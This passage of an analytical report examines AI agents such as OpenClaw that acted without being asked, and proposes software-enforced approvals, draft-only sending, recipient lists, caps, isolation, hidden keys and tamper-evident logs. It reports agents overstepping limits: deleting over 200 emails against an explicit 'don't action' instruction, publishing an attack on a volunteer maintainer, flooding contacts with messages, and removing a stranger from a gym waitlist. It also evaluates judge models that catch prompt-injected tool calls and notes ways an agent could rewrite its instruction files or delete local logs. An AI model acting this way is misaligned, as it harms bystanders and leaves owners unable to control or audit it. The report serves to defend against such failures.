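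Even in the better cases, the evidence about what was published is much stronger than the evidence about who wanted it. Wikipedia keeps every edit, and Shevlin and Schneier have their emails. But Boyd, Luo, Jacobs and Yue are the main sources for their own instructions, and owners have an obvious reason to remember asking for less than they did. Jacobs's "might have suggested" is valuable partly because it goes against Jacobs's own interest. The grades in the table therefore depend on the owners' accounts, except in the two laboratory cases and in Schneier's, where the agent's email is the only source.

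| Case | What set off the action | What the owner had asked for | Grade of prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boyd's iMessages | Unknown | A daily news digest | Neither |
| Luo's dating profile | Unknown, some time after setup | Join Moltbook and other platforms | Standing instruction, read literally |
| Wikipedia edits | Unknown | Add missing material | Standing instruction |
| Complaint against a Wikipedia editor | Editors' questions and the stop string | Nothing known | Neither |
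| Blog post about Wikipedia | The block and the questions | Possibly to write about the experience | Possibly a specific request |
| Email to Shevlin | Reading his paper during a session | Decide what to do | Neither, though the owner left the choice open |
| Email to Schneier | A 24-hour run with a money target | Raise a wallet to $10 | Neither |
| Gym waitlist | The user's message | Move him up the list | Specific request, exceeded |
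| Ash's emergency email | A tester posing as the owner | Nothing | Neither; the tester requested it |
| Ash's Moltbook post | The owner's message | Summarise the day and post about it | Specific request |

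## Proposed defaults: approval, drafts and limits on unattended runs

In most of the recorded cases, the agent's message, post or booking took effect before its owner saw it. The main proposed fix is for software, rather than the model, to hold any unrequested public action until the owner approves it. This check sits between the model's tool call and the code that carries it out, so it still works when the model has forgotten its instructions.

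Ge (2026) applied this argument to OpenClaw in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*. Ge examined the source code as it stood on 5 March and classed SOUL.md as a "soft constraint" because it works only through the model's interpretation of it. Ge argued that robust enforcement needs hard-coded permission checks where the agent calls its tools, and did not credit OpenClaw with any. That was a little harsh, since owners could already restrict tools and require approval for shell commands. But those settings were optional, and they did not check whether a tool call matched what the owner had asked for.

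In *ClawKeeper*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise ranked written safety rules as the least reliable protection, followed by checks inside OpenClaw's own program, with a separate monitoring agent that can demand human confirmation as the most reliable. The ranking is their own judgement, and they consider the monitoring agent the new part of their system. Still, an agent would find it harder to disable a monitor running outside its own program.

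### An instruction to ask first that failed

In February, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails in her main inbox to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac Mini that hosted it.

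The agent had behaved well for weeks on a less important test inbox. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction", when software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model continues without it. A large inbox fills the conversation faster than a small one, which would explain why the problem didn't appear in the test.

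Summer Yue's story is probably accurate, because an alignment researcher has little reason to invent something this embarrassing. But it depends on her own posts, and the AI Incident Database lists the parties' roles as alleged. The agent deleted her own mail, which was not a public action, but an instruction not to send anything without permission could disappear from a conversation in the same way, and a sent email is harder to take back.

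According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. That promise would become one more written rule if the agent saved it to a file. A gate on the delete command would have stopped the first deletion, whatever the summary left out.

Scheduled jobs make a written rule to ask first even weaker. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, the model in an isolated scheduled run is told that nobody is present to approve anything and that its final reply should be finished work, not a request for input. Unless the job's own text overrides this, the model has one instruction to ask before acting in public and another that makes asking look pointless.

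### Using a second model as the check

A fixed rule can easily check which tool an agent is calling or which address it is writing to, but it can't easily check whether an email fits the task. Ge therefore tested "judge" models, which receive the original task and the proposed tool call and return a verdict of allow or block. The judge can make mistakes like any other model, but software enforces its verdict.

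The test used 1,081 sample tool calls. Five judges caught 93.0% to 98.5% of the malicious calls that came from injected instructions or poisoned reference material. They did worse on malicious skills, where the more balanced judges caught 75% to 94%. The best-balanced model that could run on an owner's computer caught 98% of malicious calls but also blocked roughly 10% to 20% of legitimate ones. Combining a small local model with GPT-4o-mini reduced false alarms to between 1.9% and 6.7% and still caught about 92% of malicious calls.

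Even these lower rates could produce many unnecessary questions for the owner. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 10 are malicious. The combined judges would catch about nine of the 10 and wrongly block 19 to 66 of the other 990. An owner who had to review every blocked call would find that most were harmless. Ge calculates that when 1% of calls are attacks, only 22.7% of the best local judge's blocks would be correct.

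Ge tested attacks, not agents that act on their own initiative. A heartbeat also makes judging harder, because the judge may have only a general prompt and a checklist to compare the tool call with. If the agent earlier wrote "follow up on the review" in that checklist, a judge would probably allow a public reply to the reviewer. To avoid this, the software would have to give the judge only instructions that the owner wrote or approved.

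### What each restriction would stop

Most of the proposed defaults don't need a judge. The table compares six of them, assuming that software enforces each one.

| Default | What it blocks | What still gets through | What the owner loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timers off until the owner enables them | Turns that start only because time has passed | Turns started by new mail, other events or the owner | Useful checks the owner never thought to set up |
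| Read-only scheduled turns | Posts, messages and edits during those turns | Effects of what the agent read on later turns | Overnight replies and repairs |
| Drafts in place of sending | Delivery without a person's involvement | Drafts saved in public places, and drafts the owner sends unread | Fast replies |
| Approval for each message | Messages the owner rejects | Messages the owner approves unread | Conversations that continue while the owner sleeps |
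| A list of permitted recipients | Messages to anyone else | Rude or mistaken messages to people on the list | First contact with new people |
| Caps on messages and spending | Floods of messages and large purchases | Anything below the cap, including a single hostile post | Work on unusually busy days |

### Timers and read-only turns

Hermes has no heartbeat until a user creates one, while OpenClaw's heartbeats are on by default. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* gives a single setting that turns off all automations and heartbeats, but incoming events can still wake the agent.

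When an owner repeatedly asks for the same task, OpenClaw can offer to schedule it, and creates an enabled job once the owner confirms. OpenClaw's *How automations work* argues that a disabled job could wait forever for approval without anyone noticing. The scheduler reports an enabled job that keeps failing, and eventually disables it. This is a good argument for enabling jobs that the owner has just confirmed, but a much weaker one for enabling a heartbeat on a new installation, because the owner may not know the heartbeat exists.

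The agent also runs the new job immediately as a test and actually delivers the result. For a private morning summary, this shows the owner what to expect. But if the job is to write for a public blog, the test could publish a post. Saving the first result as a draft would be safer.

Read-only turns are a stricter limit, but they can break useful jobs. Scheduled runs in OpenAI's coding agent Codex use the owner's default sandbox settings. OpenAI's *Automations* warns that in read-only mode, tool calls fail if they need to change files, use the network or work with apps on the computer.

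OpenClaw's read-only mode blocks shell commands and removes the file-editing tools `edit`, `write` and `apply_patch`, according to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*. It doesn't remove the message tool, so an owner who wants a turn that can't contact anyone should deny that tool separately. Blocking shell commands can also prevent harmless reading. The email skill in the *LivePI* benchmark used the shell both to read the inbox and to send mail, so a read-only heartbeat with that skill couldn't check for new messages.

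An owner can give each job a short list of tools, including one that reads mail but can't send it. Denying only the tool that writes files wouldn't work if shell commands were still allowed, because a shell command can also write files or send email.

The setting also has to apply to unattended runs. Owners can choose a default permission mode for new sessions, but according to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, it applies only to sessions that a person starts directly. An owner who chose read-only could reasonably think that the agent's overnight runs were read-only too, but they would still follow the general tool settings.

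OpenClaw recommends denying the scheduling tool and some others to agents that handle untrusted content. An agent that reads strangers' posts then can't use that tool to schedule further turns for itself, but its owner can still schedule its work.

### Drafts and the person who sends them

With draft-only operation, the agent does all the writing and a person decides whether to send it. This would suit a newsletter or a reply to a recruiter, but it would work less well for the negotiation with six car dealers, because each reply might wait until morning.

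The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has written a model AGENTS.md along these lines. *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* would have agents write to a branch or a drafts folder and never post, merge or push to a release channel. If something needs sending, the agent writes the text and notes that a person must send it. A named person then merges or posts it. The rules cover code, documentation, website content and replies to issues. The document is still under review and is not yet official guidance.

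One reason for the rules is legal. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text meant to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. The Apache Software Foundation warns that projects can't rely on this exemption if they merge agents' work without reading it.

Telling a person to review an agent's work doesn't stop the agent from posting, and telling the agent not to post may not stop it either. Summer Yue had told her agent not to act, and it acted anyway. The draft is therefore too confident in saying that "Telling the agent not to post does" stop it. The model AGENTS.md is a clear and useful written rule, but the agent can still publish unless a software check or a restricted login prevents it.

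A draft can also be public. If an agent pushes a branch to a public repository, anyone can read it, even if nobody has merged it. A draft pull request to somebody else's project is visible to its maintainers. If MJ Rathbun had saved its attack on Scott Shambaugh in a public branch, it would have followed the advice about branches, but people could still have read the attack. Drafts about other people should therefore go in a private folder or a chat with the owner. In Gmail, any permission that lets an agent manage drafts also lets it send them.

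### Approval for each message

Some products already ask for approval before every outside action. Work, an agent from Mistral AI, does so before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. This would let the owner stop an angry reply to a journalist, but the agent would also ask before sending an email the owner had just requested.

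An approval gate works only if it covers every way the agent can send or publish something. An OpenClaw agent might send one email with the message tool, another with a shell command and a third through a logged-in browser. A gate on shell commands would catch only the second. Such a gate could have caught MJ Rathbun's code, comments and blog posts, which it published through the shell, but it wouldn't stop an agent that filled in a web form.

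Owners can extend OpenClaw's checks with plugins, add-ons that run as part of the program. OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* explains how a plugin can pause a tool call until the user approves or denies it. A plugin could therefore pause calls to the message tool for approval.

ClawHub's *AANA Message Send Guardrail Skill* sounds similar but offers much less protection. It lists things for the agent to check before sending a message, including the recipients, the tone and whether it has approval. The skill contains only instructions and runs no code, so it can't hold a message if the model skips the checks.

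The owner also needs enough information to decide. OpenClaw's approval requests can show the number of recipients, some of their addresses and whether a post will be public. For a payment, they can show the amount and the payee. These details appear only if the component requesting approval supplies them, and a request without them still goes to the owner.

### Recipient lists and caps

A list of permitted recipients would have stopped Chris Boyd's agent from texting random contacts, though the agent could still have flooded his wife's phone. Such a list would have helped less with the false emergency warning that Ash sent in the Bau Lab test, because many of the recipients were already on Ash's mailing list. The equivalent for public posts is a list of permitted sites, which could have kept Jack Luo's agent off MoltMatch.

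Message caps work best against agents stuck in loops. The security vendor PolicyLayer recommends limiting OpenClaw's message tool to 30 calls a minute. At that rate, Boyd's agent could have sent 500 messages in about 17 minutes. The limit may protect a server from overload, but a personal agent needs a much lower one, such as ten messages a day to outsiders. Even that limit would not have stopped the attack on Shambaugh, which was a single post.

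OpenClaw limits scheduled scripts to 50 tool calls per run by default and 200 at most. These limits stop a script from running forever, but they don't separately limit the number of messages it sends. If each call sent an email, an hourly script at the default limit could send 1,200 a day.

Money is easier to limit because it has a natural unit. A spending cap of £100 would have blocked the £1,426 catering order in the Semafor case. The cap should apply to the running total, since otherwise an agent could place many £99 orders. Alternatively, the user can approve each payment. Base's *Approval Mode* describes cryptocurrency tools that return a link for every transaction, which the user must open to approve it. Approving each payment makes sense for occasional purchases, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that trades all night.

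### What OpenClaw enforces by default

By default, OpenClaw runs ordinary shell commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists the default security level for these commands as "full" and the default for asking as "off". Commands sent to a sandbox default to "deny". If the owner requires approval and no approval screen is available, OpenClaw blocks the command.

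These approvals cover only shell commands. The same documentation sets no default approval requirement for messages sent with the message tool. The summaries of recipients and posts are for display, and adding one doesn't require the agent to ask first.

| Command mode | What happens to a shell command |
| --- | --- |
| deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs if it is on the owner's list; otherwise OpenClaw blocks it |
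| ask | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise OpenClaw asks the owner |
| auto | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise a reviewing model can allow it, deny it or ask the owner |
| full | It runs without an ordinary approval prompt |

OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends "auto" for coding agents. An owner who uses a list of allowed commands should also restrict the arguments to those commands. Allowing every use of GitHub's gh tool lets the agent post comments as well as read issues.

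OpenClaw sends approval requests for scheduled jobs to its control panel or apps, not to chat channels, because a recurring job could fill a chat with requests. If the owner has the control panel or an app open, the run waits for an answer; otherwise, OpenClaw denies the command immediately. Denying it is safer, but an owner who uses OpenClaw only through Telegram would find that the job had failed overnight.

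The owner can choose "Always allow" to avoid being asked again. For a scheduled job's shell command, the permission covers only that job and the exact command, folder and environment, and editing the job cancels the permission. But the same command can publish different material each time it runs. If an owner permanently allows `git push` for a job that updates a blog, the permission would apparently cover every later post, because the command doesn't include the post's text.

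Permissions can be even broader when OpenClaw runs a job through Codex, because "Always allow" for a connected tool can cover every call to that tool, whatever the arguments. The example in OpenClaw's documentation is a tool called `publish_page`. An owner who chooses "Always allow" for one harmless page could be approving every later page too.

The August 2026 release added several protections for scheduled jobs. They are useful, but each has a narrower scope than its short description suggests.

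| Rule | Where it applies | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A job keeps only the app and tool access captured when someone created or reauthorised it | New or reauthorised Codex jobs | Access to anything it could already use, including tools that post |
| A job can't use tools that need a person present to approve them | The same Codex jobs | Tools that don't require approval |
| The agent can't give a job more tools than it had when creating the job | New jobs created by an agent | Everything available in that original turn |
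| New automations keep their results internal | Jobs made with Quick Create or from a starter template | Messages and posts that the agent sends with tools during the run |

The captured access is an upper limit, which stops old jobs from quietly becoming more powerful. OpenClaw checks it against current settings at every run. If an owner creates a Codex job in September and connects a social media account in November, the job doesn't automatically gain access to the account. But if the owner had connected the account in August, the job could have included it from the start.

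Jobs created by an owner can have fewer limits than jobs created by the agent. If an authenticated owner creates a job without listing any tools, OpenClaw stores an unrestricted policy. After an upgrade, older jobs without a stored policy keep their previous behaviour until someone edits the policy or recreates the job.

### Whether owners read the prompts

The obvious objection to approval gates is that people stop reading the requests or turn the gates off. MJ Rathbun's owner, who had told the agent not to ask, would probably have found a gate annoying too.

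Software companies have also been moving away from frequent prompts. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* calls asking a person first "noisy for busy agents" and offers the automatic reviewer as an alternative. OpenClaw left its no-prompt default unchanged at the time. Snowflake, a data company, pauses a scheduled run when a tool needs approval. To avoid these delays, it suggests running the job once and approving its tools in advance. It also offers a mode that skips the prompts.

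Anthropic went further with Claude Code, making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to its *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). In this mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of most approval prompts. Users who had chosen their own default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch, and defaults set by an organisation did not change. Claude Code's scheduled cloud runs, called routines, have no approval prompts, according to Anthropic's documentation.

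These decisions are good evidence that developers think frequent prompts don't suit their users, but weaker evidence that people approve requests without reading them. Anthropic reported in a March 2026 engineering post on auto mode that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate is consistent with approval by habit, but careful users would also approve most requests if most were harmless. Companies also benefit commercially when their agents finish more work without interruption. Coding also differs from public posting, because a programmer can often undo a bad edit before anyone else sees it, but nobody can take back an insulting email after a stranger has read it.

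An automatic reviewer may also fail to catch an unrequested post. OpenClaw's first description of its reviewer listed the command, its arguments, the working folder and some technical details as inputs, but not the owner's request. Such a reviewer could recognise a command that might delete a disk but would have trouble telling a comment the owner wanted from one the agent had decided to write.

### Asking only about unrequested public actions

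Supporters of approval gates can reply that software could ask for approval only before public actions the owner didn't request. Owners would then see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully.

Suppose an agent runs 60 shell commands a day that affect only its owner and sends eight messages to outsiders. The owner specifically requested six of those messages. Once a month, one of the unrequested messages is harmful. These figures are invented, but they show how much the choice of gate matters:

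| What the software asks about | Prompts in 30 days | Harmful messages among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every command and outgoing message | 2,040 | 1 |
| Every outgoing message | 240 | 1 |
| Outgoing messages that nobody requested | 60 | 1 |

An owner is more likely to notice one bad message among 60 than among 2,040. The owner could still start approving two prompts a day out of habit, but two are few enough to read.

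Software has to decide what counts as requested, which is difficult. The gateway can distinguish turns started by a message from the owner, a timer or an outside event. A simple rule would hold public actions for approval in every turn the owner didn't start, unless the owner had recorded a specific permission. For the car negotiation, the permission could cover emails to six dealers for one week. The agent could then reply at night, but it couldn't write to a seventh dealer without asking. The permission would have to be in settings the agent can't edit, so that it couldn't expand the permission itself.

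Under this rule, an owner who gave the agent a standing instruction such as "Answer my mail" would also have to choose which people it could answer and perhaps how often, rather than letting it write to anyone at any time. That would take more effort at the start, but much less than approving every reply.

The rule would miss some harmful actions in turns that the owner started. The man in the gym case asked his agent to move him up a waitlist, so a check based only on how the turn began would have let the agent remove the stranger. Ordinary turns can also last up to 48 hours, long enough for an agent to end up doing things far from the original request. Actions that spend money or take something from another person therefore need their own checks, even when the owner started the turn.

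Broad permissions are a harder problem. MJ Rathbun's owner wanted frequent blog posts and might well have given the agent permanent permission to publish them. The attack on Shambaugh would then have gone out without a request for approval. A judge model could compare each post with the permission and hold those that criticise a named person. Routine progress reports would still go out automatically, but Ge's tests of malicious tool calls don't show how well a judge would recognise a personal attack.

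## Proposed defaults: separate accounts, isolation and records

Once an owner has permanently allowed an agent's posts, an approval gate no longer stops them. The harm the agent can then do depends on which accounts, files and websites it can reach. Most official advice about OpenClaw aims to limit that reach, mainly to guard against attackers taking over an agent. These limits protect the owner well but protect other people less, because the account an agent could misuse is often one it needs for its job.

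### What Microsoft and Singapore advise

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (19 February 2026) advises against running the program on an ordinary personal or work computer. For anyone who still wants to try it, the guide recommends using a separate machine or a virtual one (a simulated computer inside a real one), creating accounts just for the agent, and keeping sensitive data away from it. It also recommends that the owner regularly review the agent's saved instructions and expect to wipe and rebuild the machine. Microsoft adds that the right decision for most organisations may be not to use OpenClaw at all. Its own agent, Scout, builds on OpenClaw, so the company evidently thinks it can manage the risks in at least some settings.

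In May, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave similar but more detailed advice in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), which draws on the experience of government agencies and of companies such as Grab and Tencent. It recommends using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions, enforced by software where possible. It also advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data.

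IMDA recommends that owners avoid leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially if it can run commands or use accounts. The owner of an always-on agent could comply by monitoring it or running it only during waking hours, but would then lose much of the benefit of having it always on.

All of this is advice, so it has no effect until an owner acts on it. IMDA argues that accepting the risks "should be an intentional decision" rather than the result of default settings the owner overlooked.

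### What OpenClaw's own defaults restrict

IMDA calls OpenClaw's configuration permissive by default, while OpenClaw's *Security* describes "conservative defaults". Both descriptions are fair because they refer to different settings. The defaults fairly strictly limit who can give the agent orders. On a normal installation, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, most chat services answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and group chats have to be on an approved list.

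The defaults are much looser about what the agent can do. It can run shell commands without approval, and if it has the message tool, it can also write in other conversations and on other connected messaging services.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains the priorities behind this. The owner should first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and should assume that someone can manipulate the model. It describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." That may well be true of attacks, but Scott Shambaugh only closed MJ Rathbun's pull request and didn't ask it for anything.

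OpenClaw also has roles. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, they control which agents and sessions each person on a shared gateway can use, and they have no effect until the owner configures them. Even when configured, they don't limit what an agent posts without being asked.

OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* gives owners who want more protection a configuration to copy. It blocks shell commands and denies the tools for automation, running programs and handling files. But it starts from a tool profile called "messaging", so the agent can presumably still send messages. The configuration therefore protects the owner's computer well but does little to protect anyone the agent might write to.

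An owner who follows IMDA's advice to use several agents also needs to change some defaults. Any agent running outside a sandbox can normally read, search and message the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway. If one agent handles private mail and another posts publicly, the posting agent could read the mail agent's conversations and publish something from them. OpenClaw offers settings that narrow this access. It recommends separate gateways, ideally on separate machines, for users who don't trust each other.

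### Separate accounts and hidden keys

Microsoft and IMDA recommend accounts that exist only for the agent. OpenClaw only suggests that owners consider a separate phone number for WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram. Developers can't easily make separate accounts a default, because the owner has to register them.

IMDA also recommends tokens that allow only a few actions, expire quickly and never reach the agent. NanoClaw, an open-source agent program, keeps keys from its agent by default. When the agent contacts Gmail or GitHub, the request passes through a credential gateway on the host machine. The gateway recognises the service, adds the real key from a vault and forwards the request. Programs that expect a key locally get a file containing a placeholder. IronClaw, another agent program, also adds credentials outside the isolated environment where its tools run.

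OpenClaw's optional cloud workers are temporary machines for coding tasks. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, their credentials expire after ten minutes, and they have no standing GitHub login.

Hiding a key prevents theft, because an attacker who copies everything in the container gets only placeholders. The agent can still misuse the key, because the gateway adds the real one to any request the agent is allowed to make, including one that publishes an insult. Short-lived credentials don't help much either if the software issues a new one for every task.

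NanoClaw's vault has an optional feature that would do more to prevent unrequested posts by letting the owner require approval each time the agent uses a particular key. The gateway holds the request and sends an administrator a card with buttons to approve or reject it. If nobody answers in time, the gateway denies the request. This check covers every tool that depends on the key, unlike OpenClaw's command approvals, which miss messages sent by other routes.

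The card may still not show the owner enough. It shows the agent's name and the request's address, and sometimes a summary or preview. But Git compresses the files it pushes, so the owner would probably see that the agent was updating its website without being able to read the new post.

NanoClaw also describes limits on how often an agent can use an account, such as deleting at most three emails an hour. A similar limit on sending would help if an agent got stuck in a loop.

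### Containers and network restrictions

A container is an isolated environment that gives a program its own files and processes. NanoClaw starts one for every active session by default, without access to the owner's home folder. OpenClaw's sandbox can provide similar isolation, but the owner has to turn it on. With the standard Docker setup, commands in the sandbox have no network access and can't change system files. IMDA warns that a container alone may not be enough, because it shares the core of the host's operating system and programs can sometimes escape the container.

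The products differ most in how they handle network access. In NanoClaw, a program can bypass the credential gateway and connect directly to the internet unless the owner turns on "egress lockdown". The developers leave this off by default because it breaks tools that can't use the gateway.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw, blocks every address not on an approved list. According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, the basic list leaves out GitHub and messaging services, and owners add them during setup. For each service, the owner can choose read-only or read-write access. If the agent tries an unlisted address, the software blocks the request and asks the owner to approve it. Approval lasts for the session. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to deploy a self evolving AI assistant* adds that the policy file is outside the sandbox, so the agent can't change it.

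NemoClaw probably has the best default here for preventing unrequested posts, because a new agent has few places to publish anything. The default setup, Balanced, adds software downloads but no messaging platforms. It also adds web search if the owner picks a provider. An alternative setup, Open, adds Slack, Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp and Outlook in one step, so an owner who chooses it for convenience gives up most of this protection. The network policy doesn't keep out strangers' skills, because its basic list includes ClawHub.

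Read-only network access could also make up for coarse permissions elsewhere. A login through GitHub's gh tool always includes write access, but NemoClaw can block the types of web request that normally change data. However, Git and gh also use some of these request types for reading, so a strict rule may break ordinary work. IronClaw's rules can name particular paths on a website, so an owner could in principle allow pull requests but block comments.

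### Why isolation does not stop a post

NanoClaw's documentation is unusually frank about the main limit of these designs: "anything the agent can legitimately do, it can do while manipulated." Whether or not anyone has manipulated it, an agent can still message anyone it is set up to reach and make requests with every key it has been given.

MJ Rathbun's owner had already followed much of the official advice by giving the agent its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine. But the attack on Shambaugh required only GitHub access, which the agent also needed for its job. With NemoClaw, the owner would have had to allow GitHub during setup. The attack would have gone to the same addresses as the agent's code, so nothing would have triggered another approval request.

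Cutting off a sandbox's network access may not stop an agent from sending messages either. In OpenClaw, the gateway that connects to chat services runs outside the sandbox, so the message tool could still work when a shell command inside the sandbox can't reach the internet.

Narrower access could have changed what happened to Shambaugh. If MJ Rathbun had been able to open pull requests but not update a website, it could have posted its complaint only in places such as GitHub comments, where the project's maintainers could have hidden or deleted it. But this restriction would also have ruled out the blog that the owner had specifically asked for. This problem will often arise, because software can easily block a service that an agent never needs but can't easily separate good and bad uses of one that it needs every day.

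### Skills, persona files and background sessions

Microsoft recommends treating the installation of a skill like running a stranger's program, by requiring explicit approval, fixing the version and reviewing each update. IMDA advises using only skills that have public code and either a known publisher or a verifiable build history. Owners should avoid skills that request more access than their purpose requires.

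This review is still needed for skills that ClawHub has checked. OpenClaw says that an installation can go ahead with only a warning while a scan is pending or out of date. Its command for verifying a skill retrieves ClawHub's record but doesn't check the files on the owner's machine, so it wouldn't reveal an edit the agent has made since installation. An owner should also read a skill for any instructions to post regularly or fetch new instructions from a website, since the scans may let these through.

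OpenClaw's recommended hardened setup makes the workspace read-only inside the sandbox, unless the workspace belongs to the agent. This would stop commands in the sandbox from adding a line like "Fight back" to SOUL.md. But the agent also keeps its memory and daily notes in the workspace, so it would have to store them elsewhere. Making only the two main instruction files read-only would not reliably protect them on Mac or Linux, because a program that can write to a folder can usually delete a read-only file and create a new one with the same name.

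NanoClaw's default is a compromise. The agent can't change its container's configuration, and it needs approval to install software packages or connect new tool servers. It can still edit its memory and one instruction file, and NanoClaw warns that these edits affect every later session in the same group of agents.

Owners who want the agent to keep learning can let it edit its files and store a history of the changes where it can't alter them. An owner who read the changes once a week would catch a new rule telling the agent to answer critics.

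Zhang and colleagues proposed separate background sessions, which OpenClaw offers as an optional setting. NanoClaw keeps each session's conversation separate, but sessions in the same group share files and memory, and the agent can look up the group's other transcripts. An owner who wants to keep background reading fully apart from their own conversations would need to put the agent that reads strangers' posts in a different group.

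### Logs, a contact address and an off switch

According to IMDA, OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. IMDA recommends moving them to permanent storage, and having logging, network rules and the off switch controlled by a system the agent can't modify. OpenClaw's hardened setup adds optional message auditing and sends records to a separate monitoring system, so a copy survives on another machine if an agent with shell access deletes its local logs.

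OpenClaw's *Policy* describes another optional check, which compares an installation's settings with written requirements and reports any differences. The check could show that someone had loosened a setting, but it doesn't block tool calls.

ZeroClaw, another agent program, produces a signed receipt for every tool call, including blocked ones. Each receipt contains a hash of the previous one, which is a short code calculated from that receipt's text. Editing the text changes the hash. If an agent alters receipt 40 to hide a post, the receipt's hash will no longer match the one stored in receipt 41, so the owner can detect the change. But if the agent deletes the last ten receipts, the remaining chain still looks correct. To notice the deletion, the owner would need a copy of the latest hash on another machine.

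These records mainly help the owner, but a person insulted by an agent needs a way to find its owner. When OpenClaw publishes pull requests for a shared team, it can include a link that lets reviewers read the conversation behind the code. The link works only for people with access to the team's gateway, which a volunteer like Shambaugh wouldn't normally have.

A name and contact address in the agent's profile would be simpler. Neither Microsoft nor IMDA recommends this, probably because they write mainly for people trying to reduce their own risks. An owner who values privacy could use an alias, as long as they read the mail and the agent can't delete it. A contact address wouldn't have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, but it would have given him someone to complain to on the first day.

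An off switch is useful only if it works when the agent is misbehaving, and Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent from her phone. ZeroClaw has an emergency stop that halts tool calls in progress, and owners can require a one-time code before work resumes. If another agent runs on a rented virtual machine, its owner can shut the machine down through the hosting company's website. Owners can also cancel the agent's tokens at GitHub and the email provider, which works even when they can't reach the machine. None of these steps recalls an email that has already gone out. They also depend on someone noticing the problem, and MJ Rathbun kept running for six days after its attack.

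The table separates advice from settings that owners have to turn on and from actual defaults.

| Measure | Who advises it | Where it is optional | Where it is the default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated machine or container | Microsoft, IMDA | OpenClaw | NanoClaw, NVIDIA's NemoClaw |
| Separate accounts | Microsoft, IMDA | Any agent, if the owner creates them | None of these products |
| Keys hidden from the agent | IMDA | OpenClaw, for some secrets | NanoClaw |
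| Restricted network | Microsoft, IMDA | OpenClaw, NanoClaw | NVIDIA's NemoClaw |
| Read-only instructions | OpenClaw, in its hardened setup | OpenClaw | NanoClaw, for container settings only |
| Protected logs | IMDA | OpenClaw, by exporting them | ZeroClaw, which makes edits detectable |
| Owner's contact address | Neither Microsoft nor IMDA | Any agent, if the owner adds one | None of these products |

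### A cautious starting setup

The following setup would suit someone who wants help with email and perhaps one open-source project. It combines the measures above with drafts, approvals and limits on scheduled turns. These seem likely to work well together, but nobody has tested the whole combination.

1. Run the agent on a spare computer or rented virtual machine that holds none of the owner's files or logins. Turn on the sandbox there as well.
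2. Give the agent its own email address and GitHub account, with the owner's contact address in both profiles. If it has to read the owner's mail, give it read-only access.
3. Turn off the heartbeat. Add scheduled jobs one at a time, each with a written instruction, a fresh session and tools that can read but not send. Leave out the shell, which could do both.
4. Have the agent put anything meant for other people in a private chat with the owner, who sends it.
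5. After a few weeks, allow some messages without review, such as up to ten emails a day to six named car dealers for one week. Store this permission where the agent can't edit it.
6. Keep requiring approval for purchases, for posts about a named person and for anything that takes something from someone else. The request should show the full text and who will be affected.
7. Install skills by hand after reading every file, and don't let the agent install its own.
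8. Make the instruction files read-only and give the agent a different folder for its notes. Copy its logs to another machine.
9. Try to break the rules before connecting a public account. Ask the agent to email a stranger and to rewrite SOUL.md, and check that the software refuses. Then stop the agent from a phone and cancel its tokens.

The ninth step follows IMDA's advice to test controls by attempting forbidden actions, because a restriction that appears in the settings may not work.

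This setup is considerably less convenient. Until the fifth step, a dealer who writes at midnight waits until morning for a reply. An owner who contributes to other people's software would have to approve every pull request and comment. That seems reasonable, because each one also takes up a volunteer's time.

### How the measures would have fared in three cases

The next table applies the measures to the attack on Shambaugh, Chris Boyd's runaway iMessages and the gym waitlist. The entries are reasoned judgments, since nobody has rerun these cases with different settings. They depend on MJ Rathbun having acted without a specific order and on the press accounts of the other two cases being accurate. The Boyd column is the least certain because the cause of his messages is unknown.

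Isolation does poorly because each agent acted through a service its owner had let it use. Approval does best, but only if the owner reads the request.

| Measure | Attack on Shambaugh | Boyd's iMessages | Gym waitlist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval showing the full text and who is affected | Prevented, if the owner read the post | Prevented, if it also covered automatic replies | Prevented, if the user objected to removing a stranger |
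| Read-only scheduled turns | Prevented, if a timer started the turn | Prevented, if a scheduled turn sent the messages | No difference |
| List of permitted recipients or sites | No difference, because GitHub would be on it | Limited: it would have spared strangers but not his wife | No difference |
| Cap of ten messages a day | No difference to a single post | Limited | No difference |
| Access only to services the job needs | No difference, because the job included GitHub and a blog | Prevented, because an emailed digest didn't need iMessage | No difference |
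| Dedicated accounts | No difference, because the agent had them | Limited, if the new account had none of his contacts | No difference, because it needed his gym account |
| Separate machine or container | No difference, because the agent had one | No difference once it could use iMessage | No difference |
| Restricted network | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Reviewed skills | No difference, on the known facts | No difference, on the known facts | No difference, on the known facts |
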